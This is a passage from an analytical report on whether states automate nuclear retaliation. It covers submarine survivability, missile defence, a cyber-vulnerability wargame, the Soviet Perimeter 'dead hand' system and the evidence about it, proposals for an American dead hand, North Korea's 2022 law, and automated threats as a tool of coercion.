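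Submarines are harder still, because an attacker has to detect a submarine, confirm that it carries nuclear missiles, keep track of it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Disarming a state would require doing this to every submarine at about the same time. Small underwater drones could help, but their sensors have a short range and their batteries run down. If each drone could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take at least 3,200 drones in place at once. Getting reports from them would also be difficult, because underwater communication is slow and works only over short distances.

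Narrow passages need fewer sensors. Horowitz and colleagues name only China and Britain as states whose submarines must pass through such chokepoints to reach their main targets. The danger is more serious for Britain, whose only nuclear force is its submarines, than for China, which also has land-based missiles that can reach the United States. But a British admiral they cite thought that even these passages would need many sensors, which the Royal Navy could jam, deceive or destroy.

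These doubts rest partly on the state of technology in 2019. Since the 2010s, the US Office of Naval Research has supported work on using ocean data and reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, to track objects better than people can. Horowitz still considers a transparent ocean unlikely, but admits that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications advanced faster than most experts assume. Experts have underestimated AI progress before. In a 2017 survey that he cites, AI researchers on average expected it to take about 45 years before a machine could do mathematical research, but AI systems were proving major theorems by 2026. Better software can find a faint signal in noisy data, but it can't make the signal travel further, so AI probably threatens mobile missiles more than it threatens submarines.

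Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who believe an opponent can find their weapons may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority before they know whether they are right.

### Missile defence, conventional strikes and the end of New START

A missile defence that would fail against a full attack could still stop a weak retaliation. Suppose a state has 600 warheads and its enemy can intercept 50. If the state launches all 600, 550 get through. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 90% of them, only 60 remain and 10 get through. This is why Russia and China object to Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. They jointly called it deeply destabilizing that May.

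Automated command would help only by launching the missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived. It would not get more of those 60 warheads past the interceptors. A larger arsenal helps more directly. With 1,500 warheads and the same losses, 150 would survive and 100 would get through. China has taken roughly this path. Its arsenal is on course to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz in *Armageddon on Autopilot*.

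China is also preparing to react faster. Its planned "early warning counterstrike" posture, which Richter and Tom study, would allow launch on warning. Horowitz and colleagues report that China also invested in AI decision support partly because it feared missing an attack. As its arsenal grows, China should become more willing to wait and less tempted by risky automation, but the new posture makes a quick launch easier.

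New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to expand or upgrade their forces, and faults the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with Moscow or Beijing. Schwartz and Horowitz hold Russia mainly responsible for the treaty's end. Without limits, each side can build more weapons, both to make its own retaliation certain and to threaten the other's. The net effect on automation is unclear, because a state that feels safer with more warheads needs automation less, while one that can't keep up may want it more.

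Conventional weapons can threaten a nuclear arsenal too, because precise missiles can hit silos, radars and command posts without starting a nuclear exchange. Horowitz adds that AI could speed up conventional war until leaders feared losing before they could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might respond with launch on warning or pre-delegation. He also offers the counterargument that governments already plan for making nuclear decisions during a conventional defeat, with little time and under great stress. This counterargument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, since an attack on one can disable the other.

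### Killing leaders and cutting their communications

Threats to leaders look more immediate than threats to submarines. In the 2026 war, American and Israeli bombing killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security cabinet and Revolutionary Guard command. The New Republic credits AI-supported intelligence with making such precise killings possible. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not risk nuclear retaliation. But any government that depends on one leader has seen how quickly an enemy with good intelligence can find and kill a country's leaders. Among nuclear-armed states, North Korea depends most on one leader.

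The case in South Asia is less clear. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details. The Indian Air Force denied striking the best-known suspected site, at Kirana Hills. Indian missiles did reach air bases deep inside Pakistan, so Pakistani planners may draw the same lesson whether or not India aimed at nuclear command.

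Cyberattacks could leave leaders alive but unable to send orders. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes nuclear command posts as both the most dangerous cyber targets and the hardest to break into. An attacker would need physical access to cables or a way into encrypted radio and satellite links. Nobody outside a few governments knows whether anyone has managed this.

### A wargame with a weakness in nuclear command

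Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied how people react when they learn that their nuclear command may fail. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and a weapons laboratory. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% identified themselves as nuclear experts.

Each team, usually of four to six people, played the cabinet of a fictional country with a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength. In the first scenario the neighbour took over a disputed border region. In the second it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and answered surveys about their reasons. They had no live opponent and never learned the results of their choices, which made the teams easier to compare.

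Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team one of four sets of facts. Some teams learned that the enemy had a cyber weapon that would probably stop their country from launching nuclear weapons, and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness. Some had a similar weapon to use against the enemy. Others had both the weakness and the weapon, and the rest had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
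|---|---|---|
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The weakness did not make teams strike first, and on its own it did not make them more likely to raise the alert in the first scenario. In the second scenario, teams with only the weakness were the least likely to go on alert. Among players on these teams, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness had made them more cautious with nuclear weapons. The most aggressive teams were those that thought they could disable the enemy's command. With about 29 teams in each group, the differences in the first column amount to only three or four teams per group, so the pattern is only suggestive.

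Some teams with the weakness moved towards automation and pre-delegation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", and another wanted to bring command "to an autonomous level". A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A fourth gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy.

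This is the closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis, and the result supports it. The game also isolated the fear of losing command, since the enemy's cyber weapon left the missiles intact. But the article reports only that "many teams" turned to pre-delegation or automation. It doesn't give the number in each group or separate the teams that chose automation from those that chose pre-delegation to officers. All four plans quoted above came from teams with the weakness, which fits the hypothesis, but the quotations can't show how much rarer such plans were in the other groups.

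Players could also automate a nuclear arsenal by writing one sentence on a form. A real government would have to build the system over several years, test it and persuade its own military to accept it. Automation is an odd defence against an enemy who can break into software, because it relies on software itself. One player noticed this problem and wrote that this vulnerability encouraged both autonomous command and a return to analogue equipment.

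The behaviour of the teams with a cyber weapon suggests that fear of such an attack is reasonable. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those that also had the weakness. A little over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. Schneider and colleagues admit that such a powerful weapon is unlikely unless the victim has a highly centralized command system with few back-ups. A small arsenal run from one capital fits that description better than the American system does.

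### Poseidon and the B-21

Uncrewed weapons mainly protect a state against losing its arsenal in a first strike. An attack on a runway can't destroy a bomber that is already in the air, and a bomber without a crew could stay up longer. Crews of the American B-2 have flown missions of about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. Horowitz notes that weapons that stayed in the air or at sea for months could make retaliation more reliable for a state with few submarines.

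Russia has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapon systems. In 2012 a Russian air force general said the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo built to carry a large nuclear warhead across an ocean, is much further along in development. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which cannot intercept a weapon that travels underwater. In October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

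It is unclear how autonomous Poseidon is. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian report that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. They also cite the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who expects it to follow simple and fairly direct routes because these are more reliable. They found no evidence that it can choose its own target.

The torpedo's slowness matters little for retaliation but could make a war much harder to end. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire while it was on its way, Moscow would have to recall it, if the design allows that, through water that blocks most radio signals.

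Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon improves Russia's second strike only slightly, because it can hit only coastal targets and Moscow also wants to threaten targets inland. This may understate its value, because if deterrence requires only unacceptable damage, the ability to destroy New York and Los Angeles contributes a lot. But Russia can already destroy those cities with its missile submarines, so Poseidon would matter most if American missile defences became far better.

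The United States made the opposite choice with its new B-21 bomber. Early reports called the aircraft "optionally manned", meaning it could fly with or without a crew. However, a 2013 Air Force planning report expressed doubt that uncrewed aircraft could safely carry out nuclear strikes without new safeguards, and said the Air Force might not consider them for the task even then. In 2016, General Rand likewise said he wanted a crew on board.

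The Air Force had practical reasons to be careful. An aircraft without a crew has nobody aboard to guard the weapon or shut down a system that a hacker has taken over. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down on its territory. Losing a nuclear-armed drone in the same way would have been far worse.

The contrast between Poseidon and the B-21 fits the hypothesis, since the United States is more confident in its second strike than Russia is and chose the more cautious design. But that confidence may not have been the reason for the choice. Rand might have wanted a crew on the bomber even if American submarines had been easy to find.

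### The nine nuclear-armed states

The table compares all nine states. The entries on survivability and exposure are rough judgements based on the kinds of weapons each state has and how it organises its command. The last column covers only public evidence.

| State | How well its weapons would survive | Exposure to decapitation | Known interest in automating command or delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
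| United States | Very well: submarines, silos and bombers | Moderate: little warning of missiles from nearby submarines, but many back-up command posts | AI to support decisions; crewed B-21 |
| Russia | Well: submarines, mobile missiles, silos and bombers | Moderate: strong fear of American precision weapons | Perimeter and Poseidon |
| China | Increasingly well: mobile missiles, new silos and submarines | Moderate: fear of an attack its sensors would miss | AI to support warning and decisions |
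| France | Well: submarines and aircraft | Fairly high: a small country with few command centres | None known for launch |
| Britain | Well while its submarine at sea stays hidden | Fairly high, but its captains carry letters of last resort | None known for launch |
| India | Moderately: mobile missiles, aircraft and a few submarines | Fairly high: a small command system near the capital | None known for launch |
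| Pakistan | Less well: mobile missiles and aircraft | High: a small command system within easy reach of India | None known for launch |
| North Korea | Poorly to moderately: mobile missiles in tunnels | Very high: power rests with one leader | Unclear |
| Israel | Probably well, if its submarines carry nuclear missiles as analysts believe | High: a very small country | Nothing public |

The United States, Britain and France fit the hypothesis that fear for the second strike gives states a reason to automate. Their weapons would survive an attack, and none has shown public interest in letting a machine launch them. Schwartz and Horowitz mention two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have called for a US dead hand, but no administration has taken up the idea.

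Britain also shows that a state can fear decapitation and still avoid automation. Its whole deterrent may depend on one submarine at sea, and an attack on London could kill everyone with authority to order a launch. British governments have prepared for this with handwritten letters from the prime minister, kept in a safe aboard each submarine, that tell the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

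Pakistan and North Korea fit less well. Horowitz names them as states that might find automation tempting, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggests that a little more worry about weak command could push a state like North Korea into using nuclear weapons first. Yet there is no public evidence that either has automated a launch decision. A 2022 North Korean law promises "automatic" retaliation, but people could also carry that out. Secrecy may explain the lack of evidence, or the two states may lack the means to automate. A machine that retaliates by itself needs dependable sensors and communications, which poor states with vulnerable arsenals tend to lack, even though they may have the strongest motive to automate.

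Russia is the hardest case to explain this way, because it has the best-known dead hand even though its arsenal is one of the two largest in the world and much of it is hidden at sea or on trucks. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its weaker conventional forces, which could make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, former American officials who worked on arms control, discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

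A fair test of the hypothesis needs evidence of fear from before the decision to automate, or from a separate source. If we infer that Moscow felt insecure because it built such a system, no case could ever count against the hypothesis. The Soviet record is evidence against a fear of losing weapons, because planners assumed that even the small share of mobile launchers that survived an attack could retaliate heavily. If that was their real view, they needed a dead hand in case nobody was left to order the surviving missiles to launch, not to make up for a shortage of missiles.

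## Automated retaliation: the dead hand

A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation, with few or no human decisions, after an attack has destroyed the leadership. It suits a state whose missiles would survive a first strike but whose leaders might not. The Soviet Union built the only known example, Perimeter, and Russia still has it.

A dead hand acts when nuclear weapons have exploded on the state's territory and its leaders no longer answer. Launch on warning requires neither condition, since living leaders order it before any warhead lands. Pre-delegation can depend on the same two conditions as a dead hand, but an officer then decides what to do. A dead hand differs less from pre-delegation when it leaves the last step to a few duty officers.

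A dead hand only launches missiles that the state already has, at an enemy it already planned to hit. People often confuse it with a doomsday machine, an idea that the American strategist Herman Kahn made famous in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). As a thought experiment about deterrence, Kahn imagined a device deep underground that would destroy all human life if its sensors counted, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. The device would be frightening and hard to stop, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

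### Perimeter step by step

The best-known account of Perimeter is Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for *Wired* that draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, and Podvig's 2025 paper add technical details. Put together, their accounts give this sequence:

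1. **Activation.** The system stays mostly dormant until the leadership switches it on in a crisis. According to Podvig, the preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met. Blair adds that the General Staff, the top military command, sends part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. **Detection.** Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
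3. **Contact check.** If the sensors register an explosion, the system tests its links to the General Staff's war room. If the links work and no further sign of attack appears for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, in Thompson's account, the system shuts down, because someone is presumably alive to give orders.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
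5. **Command rockets.** Rockets that carry radio transmitters fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the launch order with the unlock codes. The missiles can then launch without any action by their own crews.

Blair describes a test of the last step, held on 13 November 1984. From a mock war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it to a large SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, and took them for an ordinary test. The exercise showed that the relay worked, but it could not show how well the sensors would recognise a real nuclear attack.

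Blair relied on Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who confirmed important details. At the time, The Independent reported a consensus among other specialists that his theory was unlikely but by no means impossible. Later evidence established that the command rockets existed, but it is much less clear how far the Soviet military automated the decision to launch them.

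### Conflicting testimony about the trigger

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes interviews with several men who should have known about the dead hand. The men contradict one another, and one seems to contradict himself. The table also includes Yarynich, whom other writers interviewed.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
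|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | It exists, and nobody needs to push a button, but it is off except in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | He and his staff designed it, but the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer from 1964 to 1990 | He first said an explosion would launch the rockets, then that the military had dropped the idea |
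| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser on defence in the Communist Party's Central Committee | It was one of two ways to launch the rockets; the other was an order from the centre |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | The system was partly automatic, and officers in a bunker had to act |

Surikov's account is the hardest to reconcile with Korobushin's. He told Hines and colleagues that two senior officials had approved his design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized." Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same researchers that the system was in place.

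Danilevich's interview, which the National Security Archive published with the others, may explain the confusion. He described rockets that would launch after sensors detected a massive strike. When Hines pressed him about full automation, he answered that "this is a dangerous business because automation is automation" and that the military had rejected the idea because it could start a war by accident. He seems to have switched between discussing the rockets, which the Soviet Union built, and a fully automatic trigger, which it probably did not build. Kataev said the rockets were definitely operational by the early 1980s, but that does not establish that the automatic trigger was.

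In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) left open whether the automatic mechanism ever became fully operational. Later evidence suggests that it did not. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that the leadership discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but did not give it enough support, and that the command system never operated in that mode. The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation but backed off because even they found it too risky. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), the military assigned Yarynich to perfect a troubled, partly automatic system, which went on combat duty in 1985. That date fits Surikov's story, since Akhromeev became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

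Documents deserve more weight here than memories, especially as the interviews with Korobushin and Surikov survive only as summaries the researchers wrote from notes. Perimeter most likely combined automatic sensors and rockets with a human decision between them. Korobushin's dissenting account is still serious evidence, because he was responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

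### What the people in the bunker could judge

Hoffman calls the duty officers a "human firewall", but in Blair's account a small team was present only to carry out certain mechanical procedures. Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post would have.

Even officers with complete freedom to decide would have had very little information. In 1983, Petrov could ask what the radars showed and whether five missiles made sense as an attack. The officers in the bunker would know only that their sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow was not answering. They could not consult their superiors, because the system gives them authority only when those superiors are silent.

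The officers in the bunker would also be working from a checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he said, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His uncertainty is reassuring in a false alarm, but it is a flaw in the deterrent if the attack is real. Soviet leaders who rejected the automatic trigger accepted some risk that retaliation would fail so that someone would have a last chance to stop a mistaken launch.

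### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, much like the Soviet doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which Moscow has not yet told anyone about. An attacker decides whether to strike based on what it believes about retaliation. If American planners thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, a system they had never heard of could not deter them. It could only retaliate after they attacked. Hoffman considers the secrecy a dangerous mistake for this reason.

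The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes three explanations from Thompson for why the Soviets didn't tell the United States about the system. The Soviet state kept nearly everything secret, and its officials worried that the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it. Thompson also thinks the system was partly meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves, which did not require telling Washington.

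The second explanation is partly convincing, since the command rockets and radio stations would have been obvious targets. But Moscow could have disclosed that the system existed without revealing its location. Soviet officials considered such a compromise. According to the documents Podvig cites, one idea was to switch on the automatic mode in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary that it was on. The warning would have come when it mattered most, but the Americans would also have had the most reason then to suspect a bluff. They had already been quite sceptical of the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

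Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. They cite no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Hoffman's statement that Americans did not know about the system until after the Soviet collapse.

### Whether a dead hand makes leaders more patient

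Yarynich and another of Thompson's Russian sources, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was designed to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. Zheleznyakov told Thompson it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, retaliation would follow even if he died.

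The argument holds under the threshold rule, because a dead hand reduces the loss from waiting during a real attack. In the earlier case, the threshold was 67%, with a loss of 100 units from a mistaken launch and 50 from waiting during a real attack. If the main danger in waiting is that the leaders die before ordering retaliation, and a dead hand cuts the loss from waiting to 5, the threshold rises to about 95%. A leader who thinks an attack is 80% likely would launch without the dead hand and wait with it. His expected loss falls from 20 units (a 20% chance of launching by mistake) to 4 (an 80% chance of losing 5).

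But the dead hand itself might launch by mistake while it is on, and leaders would switch it on in many crises that never produced such an alarm. If one activation in 100 coincided with such an alarm, the benefit of 16 units would average 0.16 units per activation. An accidental launch does 100 units of harm. The system would therefore do more good than harm only if it launched by mistake in fewer than 1 in 625 activations, and no state could test whether its system met that standard.

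The conditions for launch make some errors very unlikely. An earthquake might disturb the seismic sensors, but it would not produce radiation. When Hines raised earthquakes with Korobushin, he answered only that the system was normally off. A single real nuclear explosion is a harder case. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against one, since they could have treated it as an accident. But an explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or a terrorist attack, could meet the sensor conditions for launch and cut off the General Staff at the same time. Both checks would then fail from one cause, leaving nobody with the authority to treat the explosion as an accident. A 2016 study by Anthony Barrett of the RAND Corporation, available through Russia Matters, includes a false indication of attack from the dead hand among its routes to an accidental Russian launch.

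The length of a crisis matters too. Kataev recalled that his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. If that counted as a crisis, leaders might have left the system on for months or years. But if they kept it off, it would not have helped against a surprise attack that killed them before they could turn it on.

It is also uncertain whether Perimeter was originally meant to encourage patience. Blair offers a simpler explanation, that the designers wanted to stop a sudden strike from paralysing the arsenal. Korobushin said his main objective was a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an American attack, and that a decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site. These aims can coexist in one military, but the claim about restraint comes from men who spoke 25 years later about a system one of them had helped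 to build. Perimeter could have helped a nervous leader wait, but there is no public record of a Soviet leader who waited because of it.

### What Russian officials have said since

Russian officials now mention Perimeter freely. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Moscow newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the same forces in the 1990s, said in an interview that Lowther and McGiffin cite that the system had been improved and was working. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an exchange of insults online. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

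Medvedev's remark was a taunt and contained no technical information. Karakayev and Yesin were better placed to know, but both had a reason to make Russian retaliation sound certain, and neither statement shows how much of the decision people still make. The system has probably never gone away. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were spending heavily to modernise it, and Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that the upgrades were continuous. Peck nevertheless suggested in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, after the Trump administration announced its withdrawal from an arms treaty, that the system "may be back".

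### The American rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System used missiles with a radio transmitter in place of the warhead. After receiving a valid order, a crew would record the message on the transmitter and launch the missile, which would broadcast the message to the nuclear forces from high above the Earth. Danilevich at first told Hines that the Americans had "the same" automatic system, but when corrected, he agreed that a person had to push a button to launch the American rocket.

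Thompson notes that the United States also had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. He writes that the country therefore had most of the parts of a dead hand but never connected them because it feared an accident.

The rockets could transmit an order after an attack had destroyed the ordinary radio stations, but a person still had to give it. The United States relied on pre-delegation to ensure that someone could. Blair reports that commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter had almost exactly the same two conditions. Both countries had prepared to retaliate if their leaders were killed, and they differed mainly in how much of the process they automated.

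### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States might need to automate retaliation further than Moscow had. They reasoned that a cruise missile fired from nearby at more than five times the speed of sound might arrive in six minutes, and that stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning. A President would not have time to assess such an attack and order a response. An enemy who understood this might hope to destroy the command system before it could react, which would weaken deterrence.

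They consider three traditional remedies and find serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but this would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place its own fast-arriving weapons near its rivals to frighten them into arms control.

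The fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the President had approved in advance for different kinds of attack, and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI has failed in many ways and cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go. They also say their main concern is the shortage of time, whichever remedy the country chooses.

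Despite the article's title, the proposed system is an automated form of launch on warning rather than a dead hand in the usual sense, because it could act while the President was alive and before anything had exploded. The article acknowledges a difference from Perimeter, which is that "the system itself would determine the response". The proposed system would also lack both of the checks that protect Perimeter against a false alarm. The article's objection to the first remedy is also weak, since an automated launch could save those American lives only by deterring the attack, and a force that could survive a strike and retaliate would deter it too.

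O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the premise that new Russian weapons would leave a President too little time to respond. Russia's new long-range glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long flight, so it would give a President more time. The Poseidon torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines off the American coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades, and a strike on Washington would not destroy the American missile submarines at sea.

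O'Brien also doubts that a machine could cope with the data. In Go, every piece is visible, but in a war between nuclear powers, the enemy would feed false information to American sensors beforehand and then start destroying them. He wrote that nothing indicated a computer would handle this better than a person. AI has improved so much since 2019 that this general claim is now less convincing. His narrower point about destroyed sensors holds up better, because no system can get a reading from a satellite that no longer exists, and a system with authority to launch would have to treat the missing data as either an attack or a fault.

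O'Brien does support using AI in intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sightings until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. Software might have done so in time. To address the threat to the President, he suggests cheaper remedies, such as restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One or giving submarine captains letters of last resort like the British ones.

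The best argument for a dead hand is that it makes retaliation certain, even if part of the command system fails. The political scientist Nathan Orlando grants this in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian outlet RTVI. He still opposes letting AI decide on a launch, because people ended the false alarms of the Cold War by departing from their instructions. Automating retaliation would strengthen the threat, but it would also remove people's chance to disobey in a false alarm.

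### Whether Russia needs one more

Some facts support the claim in ChinaTalk's discussion with Vaddi and McGuire that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Soviet leaders would have had less usable warning than an American President, and they probably had to agree on a launch among themselves, so an attack on Moscow could have disrupted the decision more easily.

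These facts show a need for a reliable back-up when the leaders are dead, but not that it must be automatic. Russia could give more authority to generals in distant bunkers, as the United States did, and it has missile submarines and mobile missiles that could wait for their orders. Whether it needs an automatic system therefore depends partly on a political choice about whom its leaders are willing to trust. Danilevich similarly thought that well-protected missiles, several command centres and better warning had made automatic systems unnecessary for the Soviet Union, and that a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to retaliate.

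### "Automatically" in North Korean law

North Korea published its threat of automatic retaliation, which the Soviet Union would not do. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. It also provides that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

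The sentence reads more naturally as a standing order, though it could describe a machine. Officers can carry out a plan decided in advance, and "automatically" can mean that they need no further permission. The condition is also hard to automate, because sensors can register an explosion or a dead telephone line, but deciding whether the command system is in danger takes judgement. North Korean state media have since reported exercises with a nuclear management system called "nuclear trigger", so computers probably help to control the forces, but these reports are not evidence that a computer could start a strike.

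A standing order is not necessarily safer. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and the loss of the General Staff, whereas the North Korean condition requires only danger, which a conventional attack could create while Kim was still alive. If South Korean or American forces bombed a communications bunker to stop ordinary artillery fire, an officer who lost contact with Pyongyang might conclude that the law now required him to launch.

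The law is better suited to deterrence than Perimeter was because the states it is meant to deter can read it. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons, and the law is a warning that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The warning works under either meaning of "automatically", so Pyongyang gains little by explaining which one it intended. The difference would matter after Kim's death, because a working machine would carry out his order, but an officer could refuse if he decided that launching would only get his own family killed.

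## Automated threats as a way to manage escalation

A government that was losing a conventional war might threaten automatic nuclear retaliation for something like an air raid on its capital, to make the enemy limit its attacks. This trigger is much lower than that of a dead hand, which responds to nuclear explosions. Horowitz and colleagues think this motive is less likely than the others to lead to automation. They imagine a risk-tolerant state facing an opponent with stronger conventional forces. Automating a nuclear response might help it restrict the size, geographic spread or targets of the opponent's attack. An aggressor could use the same kind of machine to deter other countries from retaking land it had seized.

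Without automation, a leader's threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is hard to believe if the opponent has a secure second strike. Carrying out the threat would invite nuclear retaliation and be close to suicidal, so the opponent can reasonably expect the leader to reconsider when the time comes.

### Giving up control in order to be believed

Thomas Schelling argued that a state need not threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. It can instead do something that might lead to one whether or not its leaders want it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" (Schelling, 1980). His classic example is a pair of mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other won't believe him, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip,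 and the other may give in before that happens. This tactic, known as brinkmanship, puts pressure on an opponent by raising a shared risk of nuclear war.

The game of chicken illustrates a more drastic way to make a threat credible. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it in time and has not thrown out his own wheel.

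In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, pledge something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Governments have tried versions of these by staking leaders' reputations on public red lines, putting missiles on high alert, giving launch authority to officers, or cultivating an image of unpredictability.

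In all these cases a person must still choose to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation can make a threat more believable because a computer does not take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's description of a computer as "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". People would still have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it.

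Autonomous conventional weapons greatly reduce the human, financial and political toll of using force, according to *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, an article on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website. This makes a threat to use them easier to believe. By contrast, a nuclear threat remains ruinous to carry out even when it is automated, and automation only takes the decision away from the person who would suffer the consequences.

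### Fixed and uncertain triggers

A state can announce exactly what would make its automated system launch nuclear weapons, such as any attack on its air defences. The opponent then knows what to avoid, which makes a war through misunderstanding less likely. But the opponent also learns which attacks would not trigger an automated launch, and can carry those out.

A fixed trigger can also remove the reason for restraint once the opponent decides to cross the line. If the machine would respond the same way to one bomber or a hundred, the opponent may as well send a hundred, or begin by attacking the state's nuclear forces. This is a serious problem for a threat meant to keep a war limited. A state could set several triggers with responses of different sizes, but it would need sensors that reliably tell a small raid from a large one during a war.

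Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state could instead use automation to make everyone in a conflict less certain what would trigger a launch. A cautious opponent would then show more restraint, but an opponent could also trigger a launch without meaning to. The state might keep a fixed trigger secret, in which case its own leaders would know what it was, or it might add an element of chance so that nobody could predict the machine's response.

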